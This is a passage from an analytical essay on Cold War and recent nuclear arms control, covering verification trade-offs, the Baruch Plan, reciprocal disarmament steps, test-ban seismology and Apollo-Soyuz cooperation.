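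No agreed limits or inspections have replaced the treaty. In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) noted that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations.

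The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals by filling the empty places on their missiles and loading their bombers, although it considers a full expansion unlikely. American bombers could be ready within days or weeks, but adding warheads to submarines would take many months. American planners no longer receive Russian data, so they may prepare for the worst case, much as McNamara's Pentagon did.

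### Why proof can be dangerous

Inspections can let rivals limit their weapons and save money, yet rivals seldom agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors can learn more than whether a rival is complying. A visitor who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

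In their model, state B might secretly build a weapon and state A tries to detect it. Let *λ* be the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, *G* what B gains if it does, and *k* what the attempt costs. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. A offers B a reward for complying, worth *S* at most, and withdraws it if A catches B or if B succeeds. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, B complies if

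*S* × (*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) ≥ *λG* − *k*

In an invented case, *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.5 and *S* is 2.5. The expected gain from cheating is 1.5, and the expected loss is 2.5 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*). The two are equal when *τ* is 0.5, so A has to be able to catch at least half of the failed attempts. If its satellites can do that alone, the two states can make a deal without inspections, but if the satellites catch only 30%, a deal requires B to let inspectors in.

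Inspectors raise *τ*, but they may also make it easier for A to attack or out-arm B. Suppose A would be tempted to do so once B is open enough for *τ* to exceed 0.7. Then any level of inspection that puts *τ* between 0.5 and 0.7 works for both states. But if inspectors would see so many other secrets that A would be tempted once *τ* exceeds 0.4, no level works, and B arms even though both states would prefer a deal.

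Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would discover its rival's cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare, but the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting other secrets can. This trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, easy to mistake for something harmless, or close to other secrets.

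In the 1990s, inspectors looking for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in Iraq needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He obstructed inspections of the palaces and the security office the most. American officials took this as a sign that he still had weapons, although he had suspended the programmes by 1996. The United States invaded in 2003.

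### A treaty that fits and an offer that does not

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, is a good test because the trade-off appeared to change during the negotiations. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviets refused. American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets.

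In the second round, from 1985, the Americans proposed permanent monitoring at a single missile factory. They developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a forbidden type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both governments signed the treaty because they judged that the checks were good enough and that what the inspectors would see was acceptable.

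Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits this sequence well, but Soviet politics changed as well as the sensor technology. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A leader who already wants an agreement may be more likely to believe that inspections are safe. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals willing to sign.

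Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 also partly fits the trade-off. Putin said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russia's long-range bomber bases, and complained that the United States still wanted to inspect Russian bases. By that account, the war had made the same inspections more dangerous. But his demands about Ukraine and the European arsenals suggest he was also using the treaty to bargain.

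Putin's offer of September 2025 is harder to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's theory. It required no inspections, so accepting it would have exposed no American secrets. American intelligence had been good enough to notice that Russia might be slightly over the warhead limit, and a small excess would hardly have changed the balance between two large arsenals. Under the theory, these conditions favour an agreement without inspectors, but the United States did not answer the offer.

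They could reply that the temptation to cheat was higher than it looked, since Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles. Some members of Congress did say that Russia could not be trusted. But Liang reports different priorities from Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, who explained his government's position the day after the treaty expired. DiNanno wanted an agreement that covered all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones New START had left out, and that addressed the growth of China's arsenal. Better monitoring of Russia would not have met either demand. The model has only two states, so it cannot represent a government that rejects a limit with one rival because of what another is building.

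## Can nuclear rivals move in agreed stages?

Two rivals may both want to disarm and still fail, because one of them has to start. Suppose states A and B have ten missiles each, and each would be content with none if the other had none. If A scraps all ten and B then changes its mind, A is defenceless. If they take turns scrapping one at a time, A is never more than one missile behind, and it can stop as soon as B misses a turn.

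Taking turns can fail if B would rather be the only state with a missile. B will then keep its last missile after A has scrapped its own. A can foresee this, so it keeps its last missile. B then gains nothing by giving up its second-to-last missile, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so neither state starts disarming. The exchange can still work if A can rebuild quickly, because B then gains little by stopping early.

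The problem is harder when the two sides have different things to give up. If A has missiles and B has a secret, A can scrap its missiles gradually and build new ones if the deal collapses, but B cannot take back a secret it has shared. The United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly this position in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working on its own. That month, a group of advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the State Department a plan for international control, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They did not believe that inspectors alone could catch a state running its own nuclear plants, so they wanted a UN authority to own the raw materials and do all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would have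 them all if the arrangement broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator largely because Congress liked him, made the plan tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no state able to veto the punishment in the UN Security Council. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, once international control was working.

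Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June, a few days after Baruch presented his plan. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Compliance would be monitored by a committee under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Each state would punish violators under its own laws.

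*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why neither order suited both sides. After Baruch's first stage, the Americans would have known how much uranium the Soviets had and how far their work had got, while the Soviets would have learned nothing comparable. If the United States had then walked out, it would still have had its bombs and would have known more about potential Soviet targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

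Gromyko's sequence would have left the Americans vulnerable instead. They were sending their soldiers home and counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. They would have had to give it up within three months, perhaps before anyone had searched the Soviet Union for hidden nuclear plants.

Smaller steps would not have solved this easily. The Americans could have given up bombs a few at a time, but they had fewer than 20 even in 1947, and that number was a valuable secret. The Soviets would have lost most of their protection with the first honest survey. The two sides also valued the steps differently. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, while Stalin thought he could catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair exchange would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in nuclear and conventional forces.

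American officials had considered letting the stages overlap. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of research, proposed sharing basic science first, then introducing inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version the following month allowed each stage to begin before the previous one was complete. That could have shortened the wait for American disarmament, but it would have meant starting a stage before anyone knew whether the previous one had worked.

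Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. His critics thought it was irrelevant because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection. The American and Soviet bomb programmes continued throughout the talks.

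### Did either side want it to work?

The negotiations may have failed for reasons other than the sequencing problem. By August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start.

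*The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study for Congress, instead describes the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at control. These views are partly about different people. Oppenheimer's group seems to have meant its proposal sincerely, whereas Baruch and his advisers wanted only a deal that required no large concessions from the United States.

The proposals alone don't show whether a government feared being cheated or wanted the talks to fail and the other side to take the blame, because either motive would lead it to ask its rival to go first. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for so many reasons that better policymaking probably would not have produced an agreement. The case illustrates the sequencing problem well, but it is weak evidence that a better sequence would have prevented the arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review,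 finds that researchers on AI tend to treat the plan as a cautionary tale.

### Going first on purpose

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start without first agreeing on the order of steps. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, and thought of it as an arms race in reverse. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out and invites the other to do something comparable. If the other side does, the first takes a larger step. If not, the first stops or reverses what it has done. Osgood wanted the steps to vary in kind.

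Each step has to be small enough that the side taking it would be safe if the other did nothing, but large enough to convince a suspicious rival that something has changed. These requirements pull against each other, as a simple calculation shows. In the assurance game between the two firms, A should be careful only if it is more than two thirds sure that B will be too. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is sincere. A sincere rival would match A's first step 90% of the time, and a rival planning to cheat would do so 20% of the time. If B matches the step, the chance that it is sincere rises to

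0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%

which is enough for A to go ahead. But if the step is so cheap that a cheat would also match it 90% of the time, A learns nothing and the chance stays at 40%.

Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, notes the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that the method does not ensure that a rival who behaved well when little was at stake will do so when there is more to gain by cheating. The rival might match several small steps in order to profit from a large one. Osgood later put more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

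The usual example of success is President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric testing in June 1963. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book and that his approach worked. The partial test ban followed within two months, and the two governments also made matching cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear weapons material.

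There is little evidence of Osgood's influence. Bidgood points to two entries for the book in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one for a copy that somebody in Michigan had sent. The steps resemble Osgood's method, whether or not Kennedy had read about it. But both governments had just been through the Cuban missile crisis and had other reasons to ease tensions, so the exchange may have resulted from a change of attitude rather than caused it.

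### The initiatives of 1991

Bidgood also sees Osgood's method in what President George H. W. Bush did in 1991. A failed coup in Moscow that August had left the Soviet government close to collapse. American officials worried about the thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield, that were spread across the country. The Soviets were worried too. According to Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, an armed opposition group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some of these weapons.

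A treaty would have taken too long, so on 27 September Bush announced that the United States would, on its own, destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, take such weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two thirds. *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) adds that he took all Air Force strategic bombers and 450 long-range missiles off alert and halted work on several new missiles.

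Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, responded eight days later with similar promises, including one to eliminate nuclear artillery shells (Arms Control Association, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*). In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated the promises for Russia and slightly extended them.

Both countries took years longer than planned to destroy the weapons. The Americans planned to finish by 1998 but finished in 2003, because they had limited money and few places to dismantle warheads. Russia missed its deadline of 2000. In 2004 it said the work was almost complete, but six months later it declared that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise. Sokov and Potter think it most likely finished two or three years after that.

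Nobody outside Russia could verify its cuts, because the two governments had agreed neither on inspections nor on how many weapons each had at the start. They declared only what proportion they would eliminate or store, according to UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*. Russia has said since 2004 that it cut its tactical arsenal by 75%. That would have left 5,500 weapons if the Soviet Union had 22,000 in 1991, as one unofficial estimate has it, but 3,750 if it had 15,000. Estimates of the overall result also differ. NTI estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn from service, while Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with a reduction of at least 25,000.

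The governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both said they would move some naval weapons to "central storage". The Americans meant places far from the ships, but the Russians meant any storage site run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, which could be at a naval base. In 2007 the head of that department said Russia could put the weapons back on ships if necessary. The United States had implicitly kept the right to do the same in a crisis.

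Even so, Sokov and Potter consider the initiatives a success because they brought deeper cuts than any treaty had. It is less clear how much the exchange itself contributed. Bush said he would go ahead whatever the Soviets did, so his cuts were not conditional in the way Osgood recommended. The American military had little use for many of the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to give up all the tactical weapons at sea, but civilian officials insisted on keeping some. The Soviet military had already begun removing weapons from most of the outlying republics.

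Bush's announcement probably influenced the Soviet decision to give up weapons more than the decision to bring them home. Fear of losing control of the weapons explains why the Soviets brought them home, but it does not fully explain why they promised to destroy so many so soon after he spoke. Gorbachev also wanted to save money and improve his standing with Bush. He proposed following the promises with a binding treaty that both sides could verify, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved soon afterwards.

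### A dispute about 150 kilotons

The two governments had taken a much smaller step together in 1988, and its only purpose was checking. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they had agreed not to conduct underground tests of weapons larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both sides said they were keeping to it. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations.

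The accusations depended on how seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion. They measure its seismic magnitude, then work out the yield, or explosive energy, from the formula

magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + bias correction

where *A* and *B* come from past tests of known size. The correction is needed because rocks differ. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, and the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the same bomb makes a bigger signal in Kazakhstan. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give an example from 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. The formula for Nevada put it at 300 kilotons.

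In 1977 American government seismologists accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests' yields. This was a serious mistake because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If *B* is 0.75 and the right correction is 0.3 of a magnitude, applying only half of it makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 238.

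Random measurement errors added to the confusion. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons without being caught. But a government planning to cheat could not control the error, and a 300-kiloton test had only a one-in-forty chance of measuring within the 150-kiloton limit. It had the same chance of measuring above 600 kilotons.

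Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining measurements. If each method has an uncertainty factor *K* and their errors are independent, *Z* methods together have an uncertainty factor of exp(ln *K* / √*Z*). Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two therefore have a combined factor of about 1.5. Test explosions of known size at the Soviet site would also have reduced the systematic error.

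The Reagan administration preferred a different method, called CORRTEX, which required visiting the site. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. Instruments record how quickly the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading and therefore how powerful the explosion was.

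The administration said the cable method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, presents the case that remote seismology was not accurate enough to verify the treaty. But an error of one metre in the cable's distance from a bomb of about 150 kilotons would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The physicist Lamb notes that the method is also more intrusive than seismology, because foreign technicians have to work close to the weapon. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the cable method would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismometers.

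### Two explosions, two methods

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out the measurements together, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. The White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) describes a plan for one nuclear explosion at each country's test site, with scientists from the other country there to measure it. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan the following month.

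The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports, their own cables measured the explosion at 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument American officials had called unreliable, measured it at 140 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS said this was the planned size and that the American method had registered an American "violation".

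If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the cable measurements were 11% and 16% too high, well within their claimed accuracy. The American government said the test was legal and that neither side had a problem with it. By the same reasoning, a Soviet test measured at slightly more than 150 kilotons was not evidence of cheating.

*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 118 kilotons, using four seismic stations within about 750 kilometres. Outsiders could not compare this with an official figure because the American government refused to publish one, although the Soviets had reportedly agreed. Other evidence supported the use of seismometers. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and a station in Norway had recorded four of the more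 recent ones. All four measurements were consistent with an accuracy of a factor of 1.3, the same as the Americans claimed for the cable.

The experiment showed that each government would let the other's scientists work beside a nuclear explosion, though it did not show that the cable was better. It also gave negotiators practical experience for writing new verification rules. Once the rules were complete, President Bush sent the Senate the treaty and a companion agreement on explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. The Senate approved both unanimously on 25 September 1990.

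By then the limit mattered little. Both sides had been free to test larger weapons until 1976, and the United States had used the time to gather data for its next generation of warheads. Between 1976 and ratification, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials deliberately prolonged the dispute to avoid a complete test ban. The cable cannot detect secret tests, because technicians have to install it before an explosion. Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete ban, but an opponent of one also supports their claim. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw these limitations as virtues, since talks about the cable used up time. A joint stage can therefore build trust and still delay the next one.

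### Choosing the first step

The experiment worked as a stage because both countries risked little, and roughly the same thing. If the Soviets had cancelled their test after the one in Nevada, the Americans would have lost some privacy at one site. Baruch's first stage was a much larger step for one side than for the other. A step's size depends on what each party would have left if the exchange stopped there, so a survey that would embarrass one country may deprive another of its main defence.

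The parties must also be able to check each step without giving away more than the step is worth. Neither side could do this with the warheads the other moved into storage in 1991. An agreed starting count and a shared definition of "central storage" would have prevented some of the later disputes, even without inspectors.

A reversible step is safer to take, but it reassures the other side less. A state can send warheads stored near a port back to sea, but it needs time to replace dismantled ones. It makes sense for rivals to begin with steps that are easy to undo and move to lasting ones as each side sees the other keep its word. They have to share knowledge late, or in small amounts, because it can't be taken back.

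Even a well-chosen step can fail if the party that proposed it loses interest. In 1979 the United States offered to supply a seismic station for the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted within months. The Americans then withdrew the offer because of export controls they had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The other side may also want something that the step does not address. In 2013 President Obama proposed that the United States and Russia each cut their limit on deployed long-range warheads by about a third, to 1,000, through a joint declaration. Russia would not consider this without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. The proposed cuts were equal in number, but they did not cover the weapons that, in Russia's view, made having fewer warheads dangerous.

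## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union race to the Moon and later fly together?

Less than a year after Kennedy promised to land Americans on the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing how to work together in space. In February 1962, John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. Khrushchev sent congratulations and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. Kennedy replied in March with a list of possible projects.

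*The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the later joint flight, describes how the agency's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, negotiated the details with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In Geneva that June, they agreed that the two countries would share data from weather satellites, map the Earth's magnetic field, and bounce radio signals off Echo II, an American balloon satellite 41 metres across. The Cuban missile crisis delayed the public announcement until December.

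Little of this happened as planned. After Echo II went up in January 1964, Soviet observers photographed it inflating and sent NASA the pictures. They did not supply the radar data NASA wanted, though they had never promised it. A British observatory sent signals to a Soviet one via the satellite, but the Soviet observatory sent none back. A cable for weather data opened between Moscow and Maryland that October, and the two sides exchanged magnetic readings from ground stations. Ezell and Ezell report that in 1965 Dryden called the result "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation".

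Soviet secrecy was the main obstacle to cooperation. In June 1963, for example, Soviet scientists traded results from their Mars probe for results from an American flight to Venus, but would not describe their instruments well enough for the Americans to interpret the data.

The agreement did not slow the race, and neither side had meant it to. Dryden thought one advantage of the Echo tests was that they used programmes each country had already approved for its own reasons. Each country would therefore have carried on with those programmes if the talks had failed.

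### Kennedy's offer

Kennedy had wanted much closer cooperation. In Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, he suggested to Khrushchev that their countries go together. Khrushchev refused. In those years the Soviets usually said that major cooperation in space would have to wait for better relations, including disarmament. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), some historians think Khrushchev also saw the offer as a trick to open up Soviet society and get at Soviet technology.

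The Americans had little to offer in 1961, when the Soviets were well ahead. By 1963 the two looked about level. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest advisers, gave this as a reason for proposing cooperation again, as quoted in Logsdon's *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2019).

On 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed "a joint expedition to the moon" in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Two days earlier, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had told him to choose between competing and cooperating. If they cooperated, Bundy wrote, "the pressure comes off", and the government could relax its deadline of 1970. Arthur Schlesinger, who drafted the speech, had included the idea without much thought. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* recounts that he had forgotten Kennedy raised it with Khrushchev in Vienna, and was surprised when Kennedy quickly approved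 it.

Soviet diplomats at the UN were friendly. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reports that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good". But the Soviet government made no official comment.

The reaction in Congress was worse. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff he would as soon cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas" as with the Soviets. Another subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. Members who had supported Apollo as a race saw less reason to pay for it if the president was willing to share the landing. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint Moon landing with any country unless Congress consented, and repeated the ban in later budgets.

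Kennedy kept pursuing the idea. On 12 November, ten days before his death, he ordered NASA's head, James Webb, to plan for cooperation with the Soviets on lunar landings.

NASA delivered its answer to President Johnson in January 1964. It proposed four steps. The Soviets would first meet their overdue commitments under the Dryden-Blagonravov agreement. The two countries would then exchange results from past flights, outline their lunar programmes, and finally compare detailed plans to find work they could share. NASA wanted to begin with results it could check against other sources, so it could tell whether the Soviets were being honest.

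Like Baruch's plan for atomic energy, this plan required more of the Soviets at the start. NASA acknowledged in its report that it would give up almost nothing in the early steps because it had already published so much. The Soviets would have to reveal a good deal. Alton Frye, a RAND analyst who studied Kennedy's offer at the time, noted that Soviet engineers could learn what the Americans had to offer just by reading advertisements and technical reports in the American trade press.

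NASA also refused to depend on the Soviets to do their part. An engineer named Thomas Turner had suggested in *Life* magazine that the Americans launch a small lunar lander and the Soviets a large spacecraft to carry it to the Moon. Neither country could then have landed alone. NASA rejected the idea because the Soviets might back out after the Americans had given up building their own large rocket.

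### Was a joint landing possible?

Khrushchev's son Sergei, a rocket engineer, said in 1997 that about a week before Kennedy was shot, his father had decided to accept Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon mission, partly to save money. According to TerraDaily, Sergei said the decision lapsed because it depended on the relationship between the two leaders. This evidence is thin, because most of what historians know about the Soviet response comes from Sergei's recollections. The Soviet missile forces firmly opposed cooperation and controlled many of the people and launch sites it would have needed.

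Logsdon, a historian of American space policy, thinks Kennedy's offer was serious. He wrote in *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (2011) that the assassination ended any chance of a joint programme, because Apollo then became a memorial to the president. Smithsonian magazine's *Imagining a World Where Soviets and Americans Joined Hands on the Moon*, however, argues that Kennedy would have pursued the offer further only if it had helped him politically.

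Even with both leaders alive and willing, a shared landing looks unlikely. Congress would have had to consent. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for human spaceflight, said that he trembled at the thought of joining Soviet and American hardware, since NASA had enough trouble joining parts from different American contractors. Frye expected true integration to delay a landing until well into the 1970s and to cost more overall. NASA's report favoured a more realistic option, which was to exchange data from robotic probes about radiation, micrometeorites and landing sites. That might have made both programmes a little safer without slowing either.

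The Soviet Union also had no landing programme for Apollo to join. Soviet leaders made a lunar landing a national priority only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement. Logsdon concludes that during Kennedy's presidency the United States was "racing only itself to the Moon". American intelligence agencies had no hard evidence that the Soviets were competing, but assumed they were because a landing seemed their natural next step. The agencies first found signs of a launch site for a very large rocket in spring 1964.

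Better intelligence about the Soviet program might not have changed much. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell returned from Moscow and reported that the Soviets had given up on sending people to the Moon, at least for the time being. Kennedy publicly doubted the report and said the United States should continue anyway. He had wanted a dramatic achievement to impress other countries, and a Moon landing would do that even if the Soviets weren't attempting one. He also kept talking about a race, because Congress might not have paid for Apollo without one.

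### A prize that two can share

Kennedy wanted to reach the Moon mainly for prestige, to improve what other countries thought of American power. In a private, recorded meeting in November 1962, he told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He said he would not spend such sums except for the defence implications and because the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system".

Prestige is easier to share than a military advantage. Suppose a Moon landing is worth 10 to whichever country arrives first and nothing to the other. Going alone costs 6. If the countries go together, each pays 3 and gets half the credit, for a net gain of 2. A country with a chance *p* of winning the race can expect a net gain of 10*p* − 6 from racing, which is more than 2 only when *p* is above 80%. Two rivals who each think their chances are even would both prefer to share.

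Now suppose the prize is a weapon that lets its owner dictate to the other country. If both countries have the weapon, neither can dictate to the other, so sharing it destroys most of its value. Each side would also have helped arm the country it feared most.

The example leaves out two things that mattered in the 1960s. First, a country that is behind gains by appearing as an equal partner, while the leader may feel that it is giving something away, so the two don't simply split a fixed amount of credit. Second, space rockets had military uses. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, called them "a surrogate for military power", and sharing a rocket meant sharing knowledge about missiles. Cooperating on a Moon landing was therefore easier than cooperating on arms mainly where the technology revealed little about weapons.

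### How two incompatible spacecraft docked

Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb at NASA, wrote to the Soviet Academy again in September 1969, two months after Americans landed on the Moon. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, agreed the following year that cooperation could expand. The two sides first discussed docking an Apollo craft with a Soviet Salyut space station, but in April 1972 the Soviets said this was not possible and offered a Soyuz spacecraft instead. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement that May.

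The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes each side's reasons for the joint flight. NASA had no other crewed flights planned between its missions to the Skylab space station, in 1973 and 1974, and the start of the space shuttle. After losing the Moon race, the Soviets wanted to show that their technology was as good as the Americans'. The flight's official purpose was to test equipment that would let one country rescue the other's crew.

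Apollo and Soyuz could not dock with each other as built because their docking systems did not match. Both countries used a probe on one craft that fitted into a cone on the other, but their designs differed. Engineers on both sides wanted a new system in which neither craft had to take the passive role. Jenks notes in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that they knew they were designing for political as well as technical goals.

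The solution was a ring on each craft with guide plates around its edge. Either craft could play the active part, pushing its ring forward so that the plates slid between those on the other ring and latches caught. The active ring absorbed the shock and then pulled back, drawing the two craft together so that stronger latches could seal the joint. Ezell and Ezell recount that the Americans proposed four guides, while the Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who was already working on a variation of their idea, preferred three, the number used in the final design.

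The difference in cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz held ordinary air at about 760. If a cosmonaut moved straight into Apollo, nitrogen dissolved in his body could form bubbles, as it does in a diver who surfaces too fast. The danger rises with the ratio between the nitrogen pressure he is used to and the total pressure he moves into. For a cosmonaut used to ordinary air, which is 80% nitrogen, that ratio would be 608 to 258, or about 2.4.

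The Soviets offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about 527 mm Hg while the craft were docked and to raise the share of oxygen to 30%. The cosmonauts still got about as much oxygen as at sea level. The risk of decompression sickness depends on the ratio of nitrogen pressure in Soyuz to total pressure in Apollo, which fell to about 1.4. According to Ezell and Ezell, this spared the crews long periods of breathing pure oxygen before each visit. The Americans built an airlock, called the docking module, to connect the two craft. A crew entered from one side, closed the hatch, adjusted the air to match the other side and opened the second hatch.

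Five joint working groups divided up the problems, which also included navigation, communications and mission planning. A brochure in the Ford Library explains that each country built its own docking hardware to one agreed specification. This limited what each side had to reveal. A Soviet engineer needed to know the exact shape of the American docking ring and how hard it would push, but not how the rocket's guidance worked.

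The two countries still had to discuss things the Soviets usually kept secret. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when a valve opened and let the air out of their Soyuz, and the Americans needed to know what had gone wrong and how the Soviets had fixed it. In 1974, *Aviation Week* published American astronauts' doubts about the safety of Soyuz. The two countries also had different ideas about safety. NASA carried spare components so that a flight could continue after a failure, whereas a Soyuz crew would come home as soon as possible.

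Critics in the United States called the project a technology giveaway. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's space centre in Houston, replied in his foreword to Ezell and Ezell that nobody could build an Apollo or a Soyuz by reading a book or visiting a factory. Practical skill is hard to pass on, which had made nuclear locks difficult to share. Here it made sharing less dangerous, because the two sides could fly together without teaching each other to build their spacecraft.

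Both craft launched on 15 July 1975 and docked two days later. They stayed together for about two days, then separated and docked again with Soyuz's ring in the active role. The mission lasted nine days. It cost the United States about $250 million, roughly a hundredth of what the Apollo programme had cost, partly because NASA used a spacecraft and rocket left over from earlier programmes. The worst safety failure was on the American side, when poisonous propellant fumes entered Apollo's cabin during the descent and the three astronauts needed hospital treatment.

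### Did flying together reduce the rivalry?

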